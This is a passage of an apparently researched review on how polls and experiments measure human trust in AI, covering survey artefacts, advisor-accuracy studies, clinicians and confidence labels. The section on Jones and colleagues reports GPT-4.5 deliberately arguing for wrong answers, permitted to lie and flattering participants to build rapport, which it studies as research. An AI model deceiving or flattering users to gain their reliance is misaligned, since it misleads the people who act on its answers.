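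A rise of 14 points is too large to be sampling error. The first of the three explanations for a rise in trust doesn't fit, because none of the systems improved while people were filling in the questionnaire. The second doesn't fit either, because participants judged no outputs and so had no chance to get better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

People who had assumed that AI was useless in hospitals may have learned something true, since an example of lives saved gave them good reason to trust hospital systems more. But 65 selected successes don't show how common failures are. The individual examples also leave out information needed to judge reliability. The number of veterans flagged, for instance, doesn't show how many the tool flagged wrongly or how many it missed.

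The examples may also have changed what people had in mind. Someone who thinks of chatbots when first asked about "AI", and of cancer scans and fraud detection when asked again, can give a higher rating without changing their opinion of any of them. After reading 65 favourable stories, people can also easily guess which answer the pollster expects.

Scribner's account mentions no control group and no negative examples. A control group that read something unrelated between the two questions would show how much of the rise comes from being asked again. A group that read about 65 failures would show whether trust also falls in response to negative evidence. If it fell by a similar amount, the poll would mainly have shown that people's answers follow what they have just read.

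Morning Consult's tracking over a longer period shows the opposite trend. MediaPost's *AI Has A Trust Problem*, an article about the company's research, reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrusted AI and 36% did not trust it at all, up sharply in a year. The main measure of trust in Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) is whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing", which leans towards moral trust in the terms of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. A company could halve its model's error rate without changing anyone's answer, and a scandal over data centres could lower trust even if the model had just improved.

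### How Stack Overflow's figure went from 43% to 33% to 87%

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them every year. Its 2025 survey became a standard example of AI use rising while trust falls, but published accounts disagree about how far trust fell. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a drop from 40% to 29%, while The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports one from 43% to 33%.

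Stack Overflow's survey tables show that the share of respondents who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) to 33% in the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). The share who highly trusted it rose from 2.7% to 3.1%, but the share who somewhat trusted it fell from 40.3% to 29.6%. The share who distrusted it rose from 30% to 46%. Lower trust figures for these surveys seem to count only respondents who "somewhat" trusted AI.

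The two surveys seem to have put the question about trust to different groups, which may explain some of the steep fall in one year. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents said they used AI tools and 37,302 people answered the question, so it appears that only users saw it. In 2025, about 26,400 respondents used AI tools but 33,244 people answered, so at least 6,800 of them must have been non-users. People who have chosen not to use AI tools probably trust them less.

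About 10,900 people expressed trust in 2025. If all of them were users, 41% of users trusted AI, barely less than in 2024. If non-users were as trusting as users, 33% of users did. Stack Overflow (2026) narrows this range by reporting that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in the 2025 survey. These two groups account for nearly 90% of everyone who expressed trust. If occasional users were at least as trusting as non-users, between 38% and 41% of all users trusted AI, a fall of about two to five points rather than ten.

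The same problem affects the question about whether people view AI tools favourably. The share who did fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. The number of responses suggests that in 2024 only people who used AI tools or planned to use them saw this question, while in 2025 nearly everyone did, including the 16% who had no plans to use them. If hardly any of that 16% viewed the tools favourably, about 71% of users and prospective users did, almost the same share as in 2024.

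Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) gives a different reason for caution about the trust figures. It says that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which drew some answers away from the others. But the 2024 tables already include a neutral option, which 27% of respondents chose. The company also suggests that students became less enthusiastic as they encountered inaccurate or confusing outputs. This may be true, but students who didn't use AI tools seem to have joined the sample in the same year.

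Respondents' experience with AI could still have given them good reason to trust it less. In 2025, 66% complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Someone who used to accept such code and now tests it may report less trust while relying on AI more appropriately. The survey can't show how often this happened, because it didn't include tests of anyone's code.

The next year's figure went the other way. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 31% is a third figure for 2025, and it matches neither of the other two. The larger problem is that the company had replaced the answers people could choose from. Instead of saying how much they trusted AI, respondents now said when they trusted it:

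| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. A programmer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen any of the first three answers in 2026 without changing their mind. A stricter count could include only the 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions, or 23% if it also included those who trust it with many other tasks.

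The most popular answer, that people trust AI when they can check its output, is the hardest to classify as better calibration or greater acceptance. People who give this answer may be good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. But under the definition most researchers use, trust matters when the outcome is uncertain, and a person who has checked an output faces little uncertainty. The answer also describes only how people think they behave. A researcher would have to watch them check outputs to know whether they reject the incorrect ones.

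The question about favourable views changed less than the trust question, and its results also moved less. In 2026, 62% of respondents viewed AI favourably, up from 60% the year before, while the share with an unfavourable view rose from 20% to 22%. If trust had really almost tripled, general opinion would likely have shifted more. Most of the jump in trust from 33% to 87% therefore probably comes from the new answer options.

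The mix of respondents may also have changed again. Only 74 of 14,304 people chose the option for those who were unsure or didn't use AI tools, though non-users could also have said that they didn't trust AI for most tasks. Our World in Data, which republishes the survey's figures on AI use, notes that the question about use also changed in 2026, and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people visit the site less for simple questions.

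### Use and trust among the public

Polls that sample the whole population avoid some of these problems. In the United States, most of them show people using AI more while remaining suspicious of it. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults found that 51% used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% trusted the results, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Over the same period, the share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup, polling with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years.

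People may use a tool they distrust because it is quick, because their employer expects it, or because they intend to check the results. Trust in AI may also fall for reasons other than AI's mistakes. A survey published in September by AP-NORC (2026) found that trust in federal government information had dropped over two years, from 26% to 16% for health care and from 26% to 18% for inflation and the cost of living. Some people who say they distrust AI may be losing trust in information from any large institution.

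Trends in other countries also make it doubtful that trust simply follows accuracy. Nicholas Laughlin, who wrote Morning Consult's report, found that trust in AI was stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world. Many people in different countries use the same few models, which didn't get worse in the United States while improving elsewhere. However, some people use different products, and a model may work better in some languages than in others.

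Growth in use can raise trust in a survey of users even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Suppose that 49% of daily users trust AI and 30% of weekly users do, as among Stack Overflow's programmers. If daily users grew from half of all users to three-quarters, overall trust would rise from about 40% to 44%, even though trust within each group stayed the same.

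It isn't clear why daily users trust AI more. Frequent use may teach people what AI does well, or it may make them careless. People who already trusted AI may also have been more likely to use it every day. A survey that asks different people each year can't distinguish between these possibilities. A survey that followed the same people could at least show whether trust or use rose first.

### Whether people check

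A few polls record whether people say they check AI answers, which comes closer to separating discrimination from acceptance. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports that in a Morning Consult survey of 1,501 US adults in May 2026, more than a quarter said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. That share depends partly on how much people use AI, because heavy users have more chances to skip a check. Someone who checked 99 of 100 answers that week and acted on the other one would be included in it.

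*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, reported that 46% of people were willing to trust AI. Among employees who used it at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The reported mistakes are stronger evidence of overreliance than the failure to evaluate output, because leaving an answer unchecked does no harm if the answer is right. But people can only report the mistakes they noticed, and the survey doesn't show how many good decisions they made with AI's help.

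Pollsters can also ask people how well they think they can tell true information from false. In KFF's 2024 *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*, 56% of US adults were not confident that they could do this with information from a chatbot, and neither were half of those who used AI. About half of the public trusted chatbots on practical matters such as cooking, but most were not confident that chatbots' health information was accurate. People thus distinguish between tasks when a poll asks about them separately. However, their confidence in their own judgement is also self-reported, and those who felt confident may have been no better at spotting errors than the rest.

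Some polls ask people to compare AI with themselves. In August 2026, the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reported that 32.8% of executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of workers who managed nobody. Charter wrote that executives were handing their thinking over to AI "more than anyone", although managers were slightly more likely to trust AI over themselves.

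Trusting AI over oneself is reasonable when the AI is the better judge, even if it sounds like acceptance. Brian Elliott, a co-author, told Peck that AI is very good at executive summaries and less good at the specific problems that other workers face. If so, part of the gap could reflect differences in how well AI does each group's work. To find out, Charter would have had to compare the AI's answers with the workers' own on decisions they actually make. Peck notes that the survey didn't measure whether executives follow AI's advice.

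### No single reliability for "AI"

Even if a pollster asked people what percentage of AI's answers they expected to be right, there would be no single correct figure to compare with theirs, because models differ so much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

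These rates leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. But they make a large difference to how far users should believe a model's answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. One has a hallucination rate of 59%, so of the other 40 questions it answers about 24 wrongly and declines to answer 16. The other has a rate of 4%, so it answers only about two wrongly and declines to answer 38. When they do give an answer, the first model is right about 71% of the time and the second about 97%.

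Two people who use these models could both tell a pollster that they trust AI "somewhat", and the answer would be sensible for the first and too cautious for the second. If they switched models, their answers might stay the same while their calibration changed. Asking about brands would help only a little, because Google's two models had rates of 11% and 4%. The rates also cover only factual questions, and a model that often guesses at obscure facts may still write excellent code.

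## Experiments that vary how accurate the AI is

In an experiment, unlike in a poll, researchers can set how accurate the AI is. They can give some people an AI that is nearly always right and others one that is often wrong, and compare how much the two groups trust it. This is close to Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. If people trust the worse system just as much, their trust can't be based on its accuracy.

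The comparison can mislead if the groups judge different advice. Someone who knows some of the answers will agree more often with an AI that is right 90% of the time than with one that is right 60%, even if they have no opinion of either AI. Careful experimenters therefore first give people different experiences of the AI, then test everyone on similar advice.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited nearly 3,800 people online to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Participants read about a person and their date, predicted whether the person would want to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

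In the first experiment, the researchers told some people that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on other data, and gave the rest no figure. Halfway through the 40 predictions, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Before then, people who had heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the others, although the model made the same predictions for everyone. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in switching before people saw the scores, but 1.4% afterwards.

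In another of their experiments, the model was right about 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, and then made the same predictions for everyone about the other 20. How often people switched to its answers depended on its accuracy on the first 20, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated. Self-reported trust also depended on this early accuracy. So people could adjust their trust to how well the system performed. But they learned from the score only how many predictions had been wrong, not which ones, so it did little to help them tell good predictions from bad.

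Stating an accuracy figure can also raise trust when it shouldn't. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, 2018), people followed the AI more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure, even though 50% is no better than random guessing on a question with two possible answers.

Yu et al. (2019) studied how trust changed as people used a simple decision aid repeatedly. Trust rose when the system was right more than 70% of the time and fell when it was right less often, until trust roughly matched the system's accuracy.

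### Five conversations with an advisor

Unlike these systems, a chatbot can argue for its answers, and people may consult the same one every day. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people learn how reliable such an advisor is.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. For one question, they had to decide whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). The researchers had picked questions that most people find hard, and in the first experiment participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

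Each participant then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with an advisor, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. It was told which answer to argue for and was allowed to lie. Participants in the first two experiments read only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

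The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, two or none. In the first two experiments, these conversations were about two questions the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. Any difference between the groups on this final question should therefore come from the advisor's record.

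The advisor always disagreed with participants on the final question, so the share who adopted its answer measures reliance. But people who are unsure may change their answers anyway, so Jones and colleagues compared this share with a chance baseline. If *c* is a person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline is (1 − *c*)/2, which ranges from 0 for someone who is certain to 50% for someone who has no idea. In the first two experiments, participants were especially unsure about the final question. Their average confidence in Experiment 1 was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%.

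### With and without the right answers

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same task without seeing the correct answers. At the end, both groups rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the advisor in real life.

| Advisor's record | Adopted its final answer, with feedback | Adopted its final answer, without feedback | Rated reliability, with feedback | Rated reliability, without feedback |
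|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 2.5 | 3.9 |

With feedback, people relied less on an advisor with a worse record. The difference in reliance between the always-right and always-wrong advisors was too large to attribute to chance, though the differences between neighbouring groups were less certain. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no difference, and one that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times.

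Even with feedback, people relied on the bad advisor too much. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its final answer, well above chance. When a question has only two answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

People learned from feedback how far to trust the advisor, but not which of its answers to trust. When the always-right advisor argued for a false answer at the end, 96% of people adopted it. The reported totals imply that about 94% adopted its final answer when it was true. For the always-wrong advisor, the totals imply that about three-quarters of people adopted its final answer when it was false, but only half or fewer when it was true. These last two figures come from about 20 people each, so the difference may be partly luck. Still, there is no sign that people who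 had learned to distrust the advisor became better at spotting its mistakes. Across all three groups, people adopted 76% of its true answers and 82% of its false ones.

In the earlier conversations in Experiment 2, however, the questions were ones participants felt confident about, and people did resist false advice. When the advisor disagreed with them, they adopted the always-right advisor's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong advisor's 53% of the time, although nobody had told them who was right. Yet those who had resisted the bad advisor trusted it on the final question as much as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

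If a company improves its model, users may accept more of its answers just because more of them are right and pass the users' own checks. Reliance would then rise even if nobody trusted the model more.

### How a good record can mislead

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in ways other than feedback. Participants also had little reason to defend a final answer they were unsure of. Experiment 3 dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who adopted it was giving up a correct one. The chance baseline fell to about 3%.

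Half the participants saw a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The hint named the answer without giving any argument. The table shows how many people in each group gave up their correct answer.

| | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
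| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Whether people followed the accurate advisor more often again depended on feedback. Without feedback, 48% followed the always-wrong advisor and 38% followed the always-right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Feedback didn't reduce overreliance overall. It cut the share of people who gave up a correct answer from 48% to 21% when the advisor had a bad record, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the advisor had a good one. Averaged over the two advisors, the share was about 44% with feedback and 43% without it.

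The 67% were nevertheless behaving quite sensibly. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate an advisor is, and then sees it get four questions out of four right, should expect it to be right about five times in six. Participants' confidence was a much less reliable guide. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If the advisor's errors and the person's are independent, the advisor would be right in about 80% of their disagreements. The researchers had arranged for the advisor to be wrong on the final question, so everyone who followed it there was overrelying by the ordinary definition, even though following it was the better bet by the decision-theoretic account.

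The advisor's arguments also mattered, whatever its record. Overall, 42% of people adopted its wrong answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But on the study's main measure, a good record increased the effect of hints about as much as the effect of conversations. People may have learned that the advisor's answer was a good clue without forming a bond with the advisor.

### Human advisors

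In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared human advisors with an AI advisor, this time OpenAI's GPT-5. The participants were US adults recruited online. Some played the human advisors and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. The advisor was right in either all four earlier conversations or two of them, and was right half the time on the final question. Participants were about 90% confident in their own final answers.

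When the AI had always been right, 90% of people adopted its final answer, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisors may have gained little from a good record because they often didn't understand the answers they were defending. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while the AI did so in about 5%.

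People were also somewhat better at telling true answers from false ones when the advisor was human. On the final question they adopted 65% of the human advisors' true answers and 33% of their false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. That is a sensitivity of about 0.83 for human advice and 0.44 for the AI's, though the experiment was too small to show that this difference is real. People were clearly more willing to accept the AI's answers, adopting 83% of them over all five conversations, compared with 65% of the human advisors' answers.

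The AI had much of its advantage from the start. In the first conversation, before it had any record, 83% of people who disagreed with it adopted its answer. For the AI that was always right, the figure was 90% by the final question, which is not a statistically significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and "is lost rather than gained". That may be a little too strong, because the AI's answers were more often true in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers compared conversations in which half the answers were true, the figure rose from 74% to 90%. A good record therefore probably raises reliance, but reliance starts so high that it can fall much further than it can rise.

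### How far the results extend

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the model was trying to deceive people. A chatbot that is wrong without trying to deceive may argue less skilfully for its answer, or admit to being unsure. GPT-4.5 was also instructed to build rapport, and it succeeded more often in conversations where it flattered people. But the hints contained no arguments or flattery, and their track record also mattered only when people received feedback.

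The finding that people did not learn without feedback is harder to generalise. Earlier studies had found that people can sometimes judge an advisor without being told the answers. They can tell, for example, that an advisor who dates the US constitution to 1450 is unreliable. In research by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, people came to trust advisors who agreed with their confident answers, which works if those answers are usually right. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that each participant's confident answers were wrong half the time in the earlier conversations. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about familiar drugs has far better evidence of its quality than these students had.

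The test without feedback also involved only students, with roughly 50 or fewer in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, though in Yin and colleagues' first experiment a bonus of ten cents per correct prediction made no detectable difference to trust. The main limitation is that five conversations of about a minute each are a tiny fraction of what a regular user has with a chatbot in a year. An experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no learning over time, on average, among people who received AI recommendations without feedback.

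Everyday feedback usually falls between the two extremes that Jones and colleagues tested. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, though perhaps not whether it is secure. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result and still not know whether the advice caused it. If feedback matters as much as these experiments suggest, a rise in trust among programmers is more likely to reflect improvements in AI than a similar rise among people who ask it for career advice.

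### Learning over more trials

With enough feedback, people can also learn to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, provided there is some sign of which are wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 answers from an AI about which colour of moving dots was most numerous. There were equal numbers of each colour, so looking at the dots didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and the only clue to whether it was right was its stated confidence. After each judgement, people found out whether they had been correct.

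In the group where higher confidence meant higher accuracy, people at first accepted 72% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. By the last ten trials, they accepted 90% and 18%. Their sensitivity rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, while the share of all answers they accepted fell from about 60% to 54%. Judged by acceptance alone, trust would have seemed to be slipping, even though people had become much better at using the AI.

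Learning is slower when people have to estimate how accurate an AI is at each of several tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. They completed ten trials per task. After each trial, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

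The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal reasoner. Someone who starts out expecting an accuracy of *p*, and holds that expectation as firmly as if they had already seen *S* answers, should expect an accuracy of (*S* × *p* + *c*)/(*S* + *c* + *f*) after seeing *c* correct and *f* incorrect answers. For example, if *p* is 70%, *S* is 10, and the AI gets three of ten grammar questions right, the ideal estimate falls to 50%. Participants typically moved about half as far, which would leave them at around 60%, double the AI's real accuracy.

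Beliefs also carried over between tasks. When people's estimate at the end of one task was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next task was three to four points higher. Good answers about pictures could therefore make people trust the assistant's answers about grammar, which were usually wrong. Similarly, when a chatbot improves at one task, its users may start trusting it more at everything. However, the assistant's accuracy at each task was fixed in this experiment, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the task from the effect of the accuracy.

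*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same team's reanalysis of the data, found that 67% of the estimates behind this average didn't change at all after feedback. The rest moved by nearly the ideal amount on average, and people were more likely to change their estimate when a result surprised them. Some of the unchanged estimates may hide small shifts in belief that people didn't bother to report.

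### Experiments with clinicians

An AI's good record can mislead even doctors and nurses, who can check it against their own knowledge and have more practice at their task than students have with riddles. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

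Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This resembles the result for people given the always-right advisor in Experiment 3. But Dratsch and colleagues had no group whose first ten suggestions were bad, so their experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the good early suggestions. The radiologists might have followed a new AI product even without them.

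AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in a later study, the typical reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those cases, which may partly explain the drop.

Other clinicians have been much harder to persuade. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct one only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer about 14% of the time. In these disagreements, then, they relied on the AI too little and showed no sign of telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice. The paper reports that they were less likely to follow incorrect advice, but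 that comparison may include cases where doctor and AI agreed from the start.

Clinicians can lower their trust in an AI without being told the right answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiographers and radiography students, found that participants' trust in an imperfect AI fell after they saw its output. They still tended to follow its diagnoses, including some that were wrong. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones. Yet they accepted half of the incorrect ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Like the students in Experiment 2, these clinicians seem to have noticed more about the quality of the advice than their decisions showed.

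The medical studies' results match those of Jones and colleagues in showing that trust and reliance can diverge, but differ from them on how readily people accept AI advice. They also provide little direct evidence on ground-truth feedback. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and lists feedback on the system's performance among several factors that influenced this match. Few of the experiments isolate the effect of feedback as Jones and colleagues did.

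### Longer use

There is even less evidence from longer periods. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) summarises several studies of repeated use. In a series of legal decisions, trust depended on how accurate the AI was and when it made errors. In a field study, logistics professionals grew to trust an AI over time although they recognised its flaws. Their trust may have been well calibrated, since an imperfect system may deserve more trust than new users give it, but the rise in trust alone doesn't show that it was.

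The same paper warns that AI help can improve people's results while making them worse at judging their own accuracy, a change that measures of trust and reliance can miss. Such users would also find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes and would depend more on outside feedback. Whether chess players improved with AI feedback depended on how they chose to use it.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and suggests that their trust may have drifted towards overreliance on AI for complex technical tasks, beyond their ability to check its work. This could still be reasonable if the AI became more accurate over the same period. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, measure how often the AI was right, and vary whether participants learned the correct answers.

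## Experiments with confidence displays, explanations and warnings

A developer can change how much people trust an AI system without changing its answers, by adding a confidence score, an explanation, a list of sources or a warning that it makes mistakes. If trust rises after such a change, the reason can't be better accuracy. Users must either be better at telling right answers from wrong ones or be more willing to accept answers in general.

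### Confidence labels

Confidence scores can vary from one answer to the next, so they could in principle show people which answers to doubt. In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people were more likely to trust a model's advice when its confidence was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. This helped them notice when the advice was risky. But most studies of confidence scores assumed that the scores were accurate.

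In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label fitted its answer on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was misleading on seven and was medium on the other five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the label fitted, but by only two points where it was misleading.

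Fregosi and colleagues report separately how people treated right and wrong advice. They give the results as odds, which correspond to roughly these percentages if read as simple odds:

| AI's stated confidence | Person was wrong and took the AI's right answer | Person was right and gave in to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Medium | 41% | 7% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

A high-confidence label made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. They don't seem to have become better at judging the answers themselves. Following the label was enough to sort most of the advice correctly when the label was accurate, but it meant accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones when the label was misleading.

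The percentages give a sensitivity of about 1.6 with fitting labels, about 1.3 with medium labels, which gave no hint either way, and about −0.6 with misleading labels. The negative figure means people adopted wrong answers more readily than right ones. All three figures are probably too high, because the people who received wrong advice in this calculation had already solved the puzzle and had good reason to keep their answer.

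The difference between 1.6 and 1.3 is small and may be due to the puzzles themselves, since everyone saw the same ones with the same labels in the same order. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that misleading labels do harm than that accurate labels help.

Participants also rated how useful the AI's advice was, from 1 to 4. Advice labelled high confidence scored 2.48 on average, and advice labelled low confidence scored 1.87. Whether the label fitted the answer mattered much less, with an average of 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it did not. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when a label was misleading, but participants' decisions give little sign of this. Participants gave up correct answers more than twice as often when the AI was wrong with high confidence as when it was wrong with low confidence. A company that made its chatbot sound more confident might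 well get better ratings, whether or not users made better decisions.

A much larger experiment with chatbot answers found a similar effect on people's ratings. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed a screenshot of a conversation to 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI. Each person saw one answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

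Many of the screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence. The researchers assigned these signs without regard to whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62, so the signs affected their judgement as much as the answers' actual accuracy did.

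Warren and colleagues found that signs of high confidence raised people's ratings of both right and wrong answers, with no evidence that the effect differed between the two. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, so people could hardly tell them apart. Yet in the team's separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 95% said they were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate an AI's accuracy.

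The researchers then revealed whether the answer had been right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust in the chatbot rose by about 0.5 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. This isn't very reassuring, because chatbot users usually don't learn the correct answer right away. Participants only rated the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many would have followed its advice.

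Even an accurate confidence score can mislead people who misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Someone who reads a score this way will check less and may miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

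### Explanations and sources

An explanation can be more informative than a confidence score because a reader can check the reasoning for gaps. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers often cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) as evidence of this danger. It reports the experiment with law school test questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Researchers have also found that an incoherent explanation can lead people to dismiss correct advice.

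More recent work studies written answers that a chatbot assembles from documents. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair was better by design, drawing on relevant sources and covering several aspects of the question. The other covered only one aspect or came from the model's memory without sources.

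Without explanations, people trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In the rest, they trusted the worse answer more or trusted both equally. Many preferred the weaker answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. One person liked an answer because it named practical resources. Specific examples also made answers seem more trustworthy, whether or not the examples were correct.

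The same people then saw the same pairs again with explanations, and trusted the better answer more in 165 of the 300 comparisons. They were comparing two answers and could not favour both, so the result reflects better discrimination rather than a general increase in trust. However, the explanations were always truthful and left little to work out. People might read that a weak answer had no traceable origin, or that it missed important points, which the researchers listed. The result shows that people often heed an accurate verdict on an answer, but not that they can use an explanation to reach one themselves.

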